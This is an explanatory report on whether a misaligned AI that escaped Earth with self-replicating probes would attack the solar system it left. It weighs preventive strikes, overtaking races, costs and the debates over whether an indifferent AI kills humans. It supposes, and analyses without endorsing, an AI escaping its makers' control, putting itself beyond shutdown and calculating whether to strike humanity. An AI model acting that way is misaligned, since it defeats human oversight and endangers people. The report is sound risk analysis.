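# Why an escaped misaligned AI might, or might not, attack the system it left

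## The situation and the choice the escaped AI faces

In this hypothetical scenario, an artificial intelligence (AI) with goals its makers did not intend escapes Earth, settles around other stars using spacecraft that copy themselves, and must then decide how to treat the solar system it left. Whether it would attack is a question that draws on AI safety, space engineering and the study of war. This report calls the AI that left the *escaped AI*, and the solar system, including humanity and any AI systems still there, the *origin system*.

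No AI has left the solar system and nobody has built a spacecraft that copies itself, so there is no case to study. There is also little writing on the question as a whole. Researchers on AI risk have mostly asked whether an AI would seize power on Earth. Physicists have estimated how fast probes could cross the galaxy, and scholars of war have asked why states strike first. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to addressing the question directly, with a few paragraphs on an AI that ignores humanity and moves its activity into space.

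### Misaligned goals and useful means

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Misalignment can arise without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

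A misaligned AI need not hate anyone. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such a system is worrying because of its instrumental goals, the things it pursues because they help with something else. Following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. An agent has a reason to survive because it can do more towards its goal in the future if it still exists then. It also has a reason to gather matter and energy, because they can be used to run computers, make backups and raise defences, whatever the computers are computing.

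This argument describes an agent's reasons for acting but doesn't predict what it will do. Bostrom adds that such an agent would have reason to eliminate threats to itself where it can, but warns that the possible presence of other powerful superintelligences complicates all these reasons in ways nobody fully understands. This complication applies to an escaped AI if the system it left is a potential rival.

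### What leaving achieves

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician whose theory of self-copying machines inspired the idea. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) divides such a probe into six modules: power, resource harvesting, replication, propulsion, control, and a combined module for communications and instruments. The paper's design, a small craft meant for current and near-term technology, could copy about 70% of its mass but would have to bring its microchips from home. This limit matters because an AI that cannot make processors from asteroids still depends on the system it is running from.

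The word "probe" may also suggest something too compact. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues for picturing different machines that can replicate only as a group, more like a travelling industrial base than a mechanical bacterium.

If the machinery works, it could spread quickly by astronomical standards. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts an estimate by the astronomer Michael Hart that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could spread across the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007) quotes a slower estimate from the physicist Frank Tipler of 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the probes' speed. Even 300 million years is short compared with the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years.

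By escaping, the AI gains safety and access to more resources. On Earth, people who control the power supply and the data centres can shut an AI down. Once it has copied itself around a second star, and then a dozen, no single act at home can destroy it. Bostrom points out that building and launching a single successful probe would be enough to colonise a large part of the observable universe, if that part is empty of intelligent life.

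### What it leaves behind

Humans may have no capable AI to help them. They would then be slow to expand, but they have built one dangerous AI and could build another. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives this possibility as a reason an AI might treat people as a threat even when they don't want to compete with it.

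If humans have a capable AI that serves them, the escaped AI faces danger sooner. A *rival expansion*, a later wave of settlement launched from the origin system, might follow after only a short *head start*, the time between the escaped AI's departure and the rival's launch. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that the owners of a runaway AI would probably still have its source code and could use a copy to find and stop the original. They are discussing an AI hiding on Earth, but a copy would be just as useful in a chase between stars.

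Or a different misaligned AI may have taken over at home, with humanity dead or powerless. In that case, the escaped AI would gain nothing by killing humans. Its problem would be the other AI, which would have the same instrumental reasons to survive and expand.

The AI's need to attack also depends on how it left. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that controls Earth before it turns to space, and they expect it to leave behind an "AI nanny", a system that stops humans from creating new AIs or space weapons. An AI that can do this has little need for an interstellar strike later, unless the nanny fails. The choice is harder for an AI that fled because it could not win at home. It leaves no nanny behind, and the people or systems it fled from had the upper hand when it left.

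### Old news

No signal travels faster than light, so an AI ten light-years away sees the origin system as it was ten years ago, and any weapon it sends will take more than ten years to arrive. If the system is *d* light-years away and the weapon travels at a fraction *v* of light speed, the information the AI acted on will be *d* + *d*/*v* years old when the weapon hits.

| Distance | Gap with a weapon at 10% of light speed | Gap with a weapon at 90% of light speed |
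| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.25 light-years (the nearest star) | 47 years | 9 years |
| 10 light-years | 110 years | 21 years |
| 100 light-years | 1,100 years | 211 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 11,000 years | about 2,100 years |

The AI then waits another *d* years to learn what its weapon did. If the weapon is slow and the target is a hundred light-years away, the society it reaches will be 1,100 years older than the one the AI saw when it took aim. In that time the target may have spread to other stars, built defences, or died out on its own.

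Communication delays also make it harder for the escaped AI to coordinate with its own copies. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that these delays make effective government across star systems very hard, and Turchin and Denkenberger raise the possibility that remote parts of a galaxy-sized AI might revolt. Treating the escaped AI as a single agent therefore becomes less accurate as its copies spread out. Settlements a hundred light-years apart can share a goal, but they would have to act on it without consulting each other, because a reply would take at least 200 years.

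All of this assumes known physics, with no faster-than-light travel or signalling. It also assumes that the escaped AI plans, meaning it predicts the results of its actions and chooses actions by how well those results serve its goals. A swarm of probes that replicated by a fixed rule could still be dangerous, but it would make no decisions to analyse.

### Kinds of attack

Scholars of war distinguish two kinds of first strike. A *preemptive* attack is meant to head off an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A *preventive* attack is meant to stop a threat that the attacker expects to grow, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. The preventive attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because the balance of power is shifting against it.

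Preemption in the ordinary sense is almost impossible between stars. Suppose the escaped AI is ten light-years away and sees the origin system preparing to launch weapons. It is seeing preparations made ten years ago, and a counterstrike would take at least ten more years to arrive. By then the weapons would have left, so the counterstrike might stop later salvos but not the one that prompted it. Nearly every first strike open to the escaped AI is therefore preventive, and preventive attackers have more doubtful evidence because they act on what an opponent may do some day.

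At these distances, it works better to distinguish preemptive from preventive war by how certain the coming wrong is than by how soon it will come, as Vergara does in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*. Vergara is concerned with when war is just, which a misaligned AI may not care about, but a purely self-interested attacker also has to estimate how certain an attack is. An origin system that has announced a campaign and built the fleet for it poses a different problem from one that merely could build a fleet in five hundred years.

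Besides preemption, the escaped AI might have two other motives for attacking. A *resource-seeking* attack takes the target's matter and energy, or removes a competitor for them. Bjørk mentions in passing that self-replicating machines might regard humans as competitors for the same resources and try to exterminate them. A *retaliatory* attack responds to an earlier attack by the target. The origin system might well strike first. People there with similar propulsion could at least attempt a pursuit, because a probe has to slow down to arrive intact and a missile sent after it does not.

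An escaped AI could also harm the Earth as a side effect of its work, without having any reason to attack. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, and leaves the Earth in shade. Exhaust from its starships could also expose the planet to dangerous radiation. These accidents only affect bystanders near the AI's work, so an AI working around another star would have to target the Earth deliberately to harm it, unless it returned to use the Sun.

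### When a strike pays

The escaped AI's choice comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a strike succeeds and *V* the value of what success protects or gains, measured in whatever the AI's goal counts. Against these stand the material cost of the strike (*C*), the growth the AI forgoes by making weapons instead of settlements (*G*), and the expected loss from retaliation (*R*). A strike pays if

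*p* × *V* > *C* + *G* + *R*.

*V* is easy to overstate because a rival expansion might never happen. The AI has to multiply the territory at stake by the chance of losing it. In an invented example, a rival expansion would take 1,000 star systems from the escaped AI and has a 20% chance of occurring, so *V* is 200 systems. A strike with an even chance of success is then worth 100. If the weapons use up the equivalent of 1 system, the lost growth comes to 10, and a 30% chance of a reprisal that destroys 200 adds 60, the expected losses total 71 and the strike is worthwhile. If the chance of a rival expansion were 10% instead, the strike would be worth only 50, less than the expected losses.

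*G* depends heavily on timing. While probes are multiplying freely, diverting one to an attack also means losing all its descendants. If numbers double every fifty years, diverting one probe leaves the AI with 1,024 fewer after five centuries. Later, travel time limits the expansion, and diverting a probe sets it back much less. An attack therefore sacrifices the most expansion when the origin system has had the least time to prepare, and much less after that system has had centuries to spread out and arm.

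*R* has to include more than revenge for a successful attack. If an attack fails or destroys only part of its target, the survivors learn that the escaped AI exists and is hostile, and the attack may cause the expansion it was meant to prevent.

A strike can pass this test and still be worse than another option. In the invented example, the strike has a net gain of 29 systems. If giving up 20 systems for defences would save 160 of the 200 at risk, defending would have a net gain of 140, and an AI that compared the two would leave the origin system alone.

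### The alternatives to attacking

The simplest option is to ignore the origin system and keep settling. The AI gives up nothing at the start by doing this, and it is the right policy if the AI expects no rival or if a rival would do little harm to its goal.

Defence is attractive if conflict between stars is *defence-dominant*, meaning that protecting a target takes fewer resources than destroying it. People disagree about whether it is. Stone expects offence to win eventually, because an attacker can study the defences and redesign its weapons. But Stone describes this as a minority view among the people consulted, and allows that star systems might be defence-dominant in the short term.

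From another star, the AI would see events in the origin system only years after they happened, so useful surveillance would require placing instruments, and perhaps weapons, inside that system. These could respond within hours, but they would have to act without waiting for instructions, which would take years to arrive, and their discovery could start the conflict they were meant to prevent. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that taking humans apart sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a competing superintelligence. That comparison assumes the AI is near the humans. Both tasks are harder from ten light-years away, and it is not obvious which difficulty increases more.

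The escaped AI could also try to reach distant resources before its rivals do. A head start helps less if later craft are faster, and Stone thinks they could well overtake earlier ones. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed with a fifty-year lead will be five light-years away when its pursuer sets out. A pursuer moving at half of light speed would catch up twelve and a half years later, only 6.25 light-years from home.

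Finally, the two sides could bargain, for example by dividing the stars between them. A deal would spare both sides from having to build weapons and risk reprisal. But each message takes years to arrive, and each side would have to trust the other to keep a promise it could break long before anyone found out.

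## Arguments that an indifferent AI would destroy its makers, tested at a distance

Almost everything written about why a misaligned AI would kill people concerns an AI that is still on Earth. Some of the reasons would also apply to an AI at another star, but others depend on the AI and its makers being on the same planet, or at least in the same solar system.

Soares briefly makes the case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assuming an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. It neither likes nor hates them and gives their survival no weight. Soares acknowledges that whether a real AI would be that indifferent is a separate question.

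### Fuel, speed and the next superintelligence

Soares first argues that an AI could burn plants and animals for energy, which would let it do the rest of its work a little sooner. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use any source that yields more energy than it takes to reach, so it would burn living things even if they supplied comparatively little energy and it could also mine asteroids. Living things are very easy to reach for an AI on Earth.

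The Sun is a much larger resource. If the AI encloses it in a Dyson sphere or takes it apart for fuel, the Earth freezes and everyone dies, even if the AI never attacks them directly.

An AI might care about small gains in speed because the universe is expanding. The expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and each eventually crosses a horizon beyond which nothing launched from here can reach it, even at the speed of light. An AI that launches its probes slightly earlier, or makes them slightly faster, can reach galaxies that it otherwise couldn't.

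Soares's other reason, unrelated to resources, is that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another. The second could be a match for the first, even if people by themselves may not be. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they come up with next. He also claims that killing people would be easier than monitoring them. One commenter on the essay doubted this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with that person's own body.

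### Why wouldn't it just go to space?

A broader version of the asteroid objection is that the universe is enormous, so an AI would go off into space and leave the Earth alone. The usual reply is that an AI can strip the Earth and still leave, and that stripping it may even help, since the closest materials are the easiest to use for building the first ships.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that the size of the solar system does not make people safe. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI with a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but won't hand it over just because someone asks, and an AI would likewise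 need a reason to give up even a little energy.

People may not be able to keep the sunlight by trading with the AI. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries will go on existing. If the AI can make more of what it wants with the Earth's sunlight than people can, it does better by taking the sunlight than by trading for what they produce.

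All this requires an AI that wants every last bit of sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect one. First, an AI with a hundred different wants probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help satisfy. Second, if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, the company would count that as a failure and build a new one. This example fits an escaped AI better than anything else in the essay, because leaving quietly does nothing to stop the people left behind from trying again.

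Yudkowsky and Soares haven't softened their position since. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses why an AI wouldn't leave us alone in such a big universe, according to the companion website's *Resources for Chapter 5*. Another page there, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, gives their current view that the most likely result of rushing to build superintelligence is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty.

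### Reasons to leave people alive

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied underneath *But why would the AI kill us?* that the argument needed numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mostly set the AI back by delaying it, perhaps by a month or so, because it would have to industrialise more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could outweigh that loss. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

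Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops this reply in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AI might keep people alive because it cares about them a little, or because others might reward it for doing so, such as aliens it could one day meet. The reward could also come through *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never contact each other cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

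A related idea is that humans who keep control of their future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to be kind. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* (2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that Soares has argued against it at length.

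Christiano and Greenblatt both put rough numbers on what would happen if misaligned AI took over the Earth:

| Estimate | Mass death | Extinction or close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, replying to Soares | about 50% chance that billions die | none given |
| Greenblatt, replying to Soares | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die | 33% chance that everyone dies |
| Greenblatt, after revising that reply | 40% chance that more than half die | 20% chance that more than 99% die |
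| Greenblatt, September 2025 | about half of all people die on average | 25% chance of extinction |

In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI's industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at 35%, up from about 25%. None of these figures comes from a model or data, and Greenblatt describes the 2025 post as low-effort notes. Still, the figures show that people who take the danger of a takeover seriously can doubt that it would kill everyone.

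The main dispute is over what it means for an AI to care "a little". A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly likes humans might find a use it prefers to helping them for every galaxy. Greenblatt answered that the relevant kind of caring is a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however much could be done with that share. Humans often care in this way, and most would not kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy. But Greenblatt concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not care in this way.

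Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website. They think an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first, as a conservationist with enough power might edit painful parasites out of nature. It might keep people as digitised minds in an isolated computer, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Very few ways of caring slightly about humans would give them a life they'd want.

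Some also argue that a misaligned AI would avoid or ignore humans, as most species do with one another. They accept that a more capable AI could wipe humans out more easily, but say it could also stay out of their way more easily, so we can't predict from its capability alone which it would do. A homeowner will destroy a wasps' nest under the roof but won't walk into the forest to look for more. This argument is weaker on Earth, where being ignored can be fatal. Humans have driven many species to extinction without noticing them, by using the land those species lived on.

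### When the AI is already somewhere else

The energy from burning the Earth's living things would no longer motivate an AI at another star. Soares estimates that burning them all would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth catches only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so a Dyson sphere around the Sun would collect the same amount in less than half a millisecond. That gain is too small to make an AI choose one star over another for its next probe.

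The danger of freezing goes away too, as long as the AI builds its Dyson spheres around other stars. Yudkowsky compares an AI asked to spare some sunlight to Arnault refusing to give away $77, which assumes that the AI already has the Sun's energy. An AI that has left doesn't have it, so it gives up nothing by leaving the Sun alone and would have to use resources to take it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether such an AI would do so.

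The comparison understates what the AI would gain by returning, because it counts only the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and the AI could take the Sun's entire output. That would double the energy of an AI that already had one similar star, but add only 0.1% for an AI that had a thousand. An uninhabited system with a similar star would provide just as much energy, and nobody would be there to defend it.

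An escaped AI's hurry to expand is a reason for it to leave the Earth alone. An AI still on Earth and racing to catch distant galaxies might burn whatever is closest to launch its first probes, but once they are away, going back for the Sun would use ships that could have been travelling outwards. In the comments on the 2025 post, Greenblatt argues that the initial delay is nearly all an AI would lose by sparing people. Letting them keep an entire star for good would take far less than one part in 100 billion billion of what the AI could eventually have, provided that it is patient and doesn't specially value nearby resources. For an escaped AI, sparing people no longer delays its departure. One star would be a much larger share for an AI that had settled only ten, but that AI would also have the most empty stars still to choose from.

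The answer that an AI "can do both" is therefore weaker once the AI has left. On Earth, an AI can strip the planet and leave, and stripping it helps the AI leave. From another star, the AI has to choose, because each ship it sends back is one it doesn't send somewhere else. This tradeoff matters less as the AI fills the space around it and runs out of easy places to go.

Soares's worry about the next superintelligence still applies when the AI and its makers no longer share a planet. If anything, it is more serious for an AI that has left without first taking over, because its makers still have their laboratories and now know that their last attempt escaped. Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?", and an AI spreading outwards from the solar system would have its makers behind it.

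Distance changes how hard it would be for the AI to deal with its makers. Soares's argument assumes that killing people is easier than making the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever they build. That may be true on Earth, where people are close by and can reach everything the AI owns. From another star, the AI would have to win an attack across light-years to kill them, while it would get some of the robustness anyway because it is already spreading to more stars. By the time its weapons arrived, the superintelligence it hoped to prevent might already exist and be able to defend against them.

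In Christiano's view, even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources and keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. That may be right about humans, but it doesn't answer Soares, who is concerned about the AI they might build. Unlike an AI that has taken over the Earth, one that has merely escaped can't stop humans from building another, and after a few decades it may face a rival with abilities like its own.

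The two also disagree about whether AIs would fight long wars over resources. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because an AI at war would risk losing if it slowed down or left resources unused. Soares doesn't expect such wars to last, and suspects the disagreement is about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. An AI that fled because it couldn't win at home never had that advantage, so an escape of this kind would already be closer to Christiano's picture than to Soares's.

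### Whether mercy still matters

A slight concern for people can protect them much more easily once the AI has left. On Earth, that concern has to be strong enough to justify slowing down an industrial expansion, but an AI at another star may give up nothing by sparing them. Any wish to edit people also hardly matters if the AI isn't there to do it. The hope of selling living humans to aliens is another reason to leave them alone, though an AI that took scans of human brains with it might think it could sell those instead.

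The same slight concern would do little to hold back an AI that felt threatened. Even for an AI on Earth, Greenblatt doesn't expect very small motivations to prevent many of the deaths that come from seizing power or holding on to it. If a rival launched from the origin system could take a large part of the AI's territory, a preference worth a billionth of its resources wouldn't stop it from attacking, and only a strong concern for people might.

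A wish to harm people, or a plan for the Earth in particular, would not weaken with distance. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth itself into a giant data centre, or that doesn't like humans. Such an AI wouldn't accept an empty star as a substitute. Greenblatt considers motives to kill people unlikely, giving them a 4% chance of causing extinction after a takeover. An AI might become fixated on humans because they appear so often in its training, but Greenblatt thinks that on reflection it would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive today.

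Greenblatt's figures also give a rough idea of how much of the danger comes from living alongside the AI. Of the 25% chance of extinction in the 2025 post, about 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, which kills people by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart. The rest is split about evenly between the AI wanting to kill people and killing them to gain or keep power. These percentages are for a takeover and don't carry over to an AI that has left, but the largest part of the risk depends on the AI being here.

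This does not make the origin system permanently safe from an indifferent AI. In a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, Soares describes an AI that leaves the solar system at close to light speed and rips apart one star after another, including stars with young alien civilisations around them. The aliens haven't threatened the AI or attracted its attention, but they live around stars that it can use.

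An escaped AI that tries to claim every star it can would also try to claim the Sun. If it spread in all directions, it would surround the system it left, and after a thousand years the Sun could be much closer to its oldest settlements than any other unclaimed star. Indifference wouldn't make the AI return early or single out its makers, but it wouldn't make the AI avoid their system either. If the origin system posed no threat, the time of the AI's return would depend mainly on how the Sun compared with the other stars still available.

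## Calculations of what a rival expansion could take

An escaped AI that doesn't need the Sun and has no feelings about humans could still want to stop a rival from settling the stars it is heading for. A preventive strike would protect whatever the rival could otherwise take. That amount depends mostly on the length of the AI's head start and how much faster the rival can travel.

### When a later fleet catches up

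Suppose the AI's probes spread outwards at speed *v* and a rival sets out *T* years later at a faster speed *u*. After *t* years the AI's front has covered a distance *vt* and the rival has covered *u*(*t* − *T*). The rival draws level when the two are equal, which happens at

*t* = *uT*/(*u* − *v*),

counted from the AI's departure. With a head start of 100 years, this gives:

| AI's speed | Rival's speed | Rival catches up after | Distance from home | Warning at the front |
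| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of light speed | 90% | 225 years | 112 light-years | 25 years |
| 80% | 90% | 900 years | 720 light-years | 400 years |
| 89% | 90% | 9,000 years | 8,010 light-years | about 8,100 years |
| 90% | 90% | never | – | – |

If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, the AI gets the stars within the overtaking distance and the rival gets the rest. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. At that density, the AI would hold about 24,000 systems in the first row and about 6 million in the second. The Milky Way has roughly 250 billion stars, so the rival could take nearly all of it in both cases. At equal speeds, the rival could take nothing in any direction that the AI had already settled.

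The last column shows the time between the rival's launch becoming visible at the AI's front and the rival arriving there. In the first row, light from the launch takes 100 years to reach the front, and the rival arrives 25 years after the light. The AI could keep its lead permanently if settlements near the front started launching probes at the rival's speed before the rival went past. Twenty-five years may be too short for that, so an AI that expected a chase would do better to keep improving its ships without waiting for evidence of one. This would take far fewer resources than a war.

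The speed in the rule is an average that includes stops. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in 31 years. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next, so most of the planet is mined in the last four years. An AI that stopped for 31 years at every star to do this, and travelled ten light-years between stops at 80% of light speed, would average only 23% of light speed. A rival flying nonstop at half light speed would overtake it. Armstrong and Sandberg recommend long direct flights for this reason, and think two or three stages would be enough to settle every star within reach.

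A rival might also delay its launch to build faster ships. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) cites a result by Kennedy that if travel speeds grow exponentially, there is a best time to leave, well before ships get close to light speed, and anyone who leaves after it arrives later. Light speed also limits how late a rival can leave and still arrive first. A probe travelling at half light speed reaches a star 100 light-years away in 200 years, and nothing that leaves more than 100 years after it can get there first.

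### What limits speed

The rival's advantage is largest when one side has much better ships, so it matters whether both sides would eventually reach the same limits. In a study written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg examined how fast a civilisation with fully developed technology could settle the universe, and by what means, assuming it had self-replicating probes and could convert matter into energy at will.

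If such a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its material into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f* ²) times the speed of light. Using half the material as fuel gives 87% of light speed, and using 90% gives 99.5%. A side with far more material therefore gains little extra speed once its probes are going fast.

Stopping is harder, because a probe has to carry the fuel for it. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe must weigh 3.7 times its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and almost 20 times its payload to stop from 99.5%. Real engines would do much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a 30-gram payload needs a fusion rocket weighing 13.6 tonnes to stop from 80% of light speed, and over a billion tonnes to stop from 99%. An antimatter rocket with a starting mass of 3.2 kilograms could stop it from 99%.

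Dust also limits expansion. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit an unshielded probe as hard as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, and two at lower speeds. Sandberg finds that the number of spares needed grows exponentially with distance, though heavier probes can survive larger grains. Gas between the stars also heats a fast probe, and a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed.

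Two technologically mature sides would probably reach similar top speeds, and a century's head start would then protect a large part of the galaxy. A big difference in speed is more likely early on, if one side has an engine that the other lacks. If an AI left a century earlier using fusion at 80% of light speed, an antimatter fleet at 99% would overtake it about 520 years after the AI's departure.

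### Why the richer side wins a fair race

Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and compete for the same destinations. The group with more resources can send equally heavy probes to every target and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to the targets it wants most. But if each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one can do the same and still arrive first, shutting the other out completely.

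This result depends on both sides being able to see and react. A poorer group that launches early and in secret might win some targets. Once both sides have reached the maximum speed, extra resources can't make probes faster, but they can build more of them. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets, since some of the competitor's probes may fail on the way.

A poorer group can also become the richer one. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The other group's probes can only reach 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If the second group first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years, but it loses if it collects for less than 7 years or more than 40. Sandberg assumes that the group can use new resources quickly.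 If building up an industry takes decades, the advantage may disappear over a distance this short.

An escaped AI might start with only a handful of probes, while the origin system would have the Sun, the planets and any existing industry. If the AI spread at half light speed without stopping, it would have about 2,000 systems within reach after a century. If it stopped to build at every star, its average speed would be 23% of light speed, and it would have about 200 within reach. Either way, it would then have far more than the single system it left, and by Sandberg's reasoning it could win a race without attacking anyone. A rival would be most dangerous to it in the first few decades, when it would have the fewest probes to spare for a war.

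Sandberg's result would not fully apply, because neither side would see the other clearly enough. News would arrive years late, so the AI could not match each launch as it happened. It also could not quickly combine the output of 200 stars scattered across dozens of light-years. More resources would still help the AI but wouldn't guarantee that it shut its rival out.

### Directions left empty

The overtaking rule compares two fleets heading the same way, but a rival that can't win that race can go in another direction. Suppose the AI settles a star ten light-years from the Sun, travelling at half light speed. It arrives after 20 years, spends 31 years building an industry, and sends probes back towards the stars on the far side of the Sun. The probes pass the Sun 71 years after the AI left it. A rival that left the Sun before then at the same speed would reach every star on the far side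 first.

The AI could avoid this by sending probes in every direction from the start, if it had enough of them. Once it controlled a single star, energy would not be much of an obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that could be reached, with a swarm of collectors around the Sun running at one-third efficiency:

| Engine for stopping | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram payload | Time, 500-tonne payload |
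| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and construct an industry from it. Armstrong and Sandberg based that weight on a comparison with acorns, which build trees from about a gram of material. Their heavier figure, 500 tonnes, comes from a 1980 design for a self-copying probe. If probes need to be that heavy, reaching every galaxy within range would take thousands of years of a star's energy output rather than hours. They also warn that leaving our small group of galaxies would be difficult if there were ten times as much large dust between the galaxies. Settling the Milky Way is easier because the probes can travel more slowly.

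They suggest that a group that wanted to stop others from escaping could send "police probes" everywhere first, even to places it had no use for. An escaped AI could do the same to deny its rival territory without attacking anyone, though any probe in the rival's path might have to defend itself.

These calculations matter only if someone in the origin system wants to expand. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short essay on conflict between AIs, argues that there might be no one who does. If companies, armies and governments control the AIs that serve humans, those institutions may oppose settling space or have no mandate to do it. The escaped AI would then have no expansion to prevent, and could outgrow the system it left. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that everyone in a civilisation would hold back. People who want to spread life,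 religious groups and people fleeing their rulers would all have reasons to go, and as energy becomes more plentiful, smaller groups would be able to. The essay's scenario is quite plausible over a few years, but seems much less likely over a thousand, because every group able to launch a probe would have to keep choosing not to.

### The race for other galaxies

A century's head start matters much less over intergalactic distances. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away out of reach. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The overtaking rule still works at this scale if we use present-day distances, because expansion reduces both fleets' progress in the same proportion.

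Near light speed, a rival that launched 100 years after the AI but traveled faster by one part in 100 million would catch up after about 10 billion light-years. The region beyond that contains about 78% of the volume that either side could ever reach. To protect the Milky Way, out to 100,000 light-years, the AI's probes would only have to be within about 0.1% of the rival's speed. A strike could therefore protect billions of galaxies for the AI even if its own galaxy was already secure, but this would matter to the AI only if it cared about galaxies so far away.

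Such small differences in speed would be hard to predict. A detour around dust or a delay at a stopping point could easily matter more, so the distant part of the race would depend partly on chance. If the speeds are exactly equal, the first fleet stays ahead. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) relies on the same geometry to model self-spreading technology across an expanding universe. When every newly reached galaxy launches its own wave at the same speed, none of these later waves can get ahead of the first. The AI's head start would also put some galaxies permanently beyond the reach of a rival of equal speed, but at close to light speed, a century's head start would secure only about 300 of them.

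### What the origin system itself is worth

The origin system's resources are a separate and much weaker reason to attack. If the AI is ten light-years from the Sun, a sphere centered on the AI and reaching the Sun would contain about 17 star systems at Sandberg's density. At 50 light-years, it would contain about 2,000. The Sun is better than most of them, since the average star has half its mass and gives off much less than half its light, but it isn't exceptional. Alpha Centauri A, just over four light-years from the Sun, is about 50% brighter, and Sirius, under nine light-years away, is about 25 times as bright. By Ord's figures, the Sun supplies about one part in 100 billion of the Milky Way's starlight.

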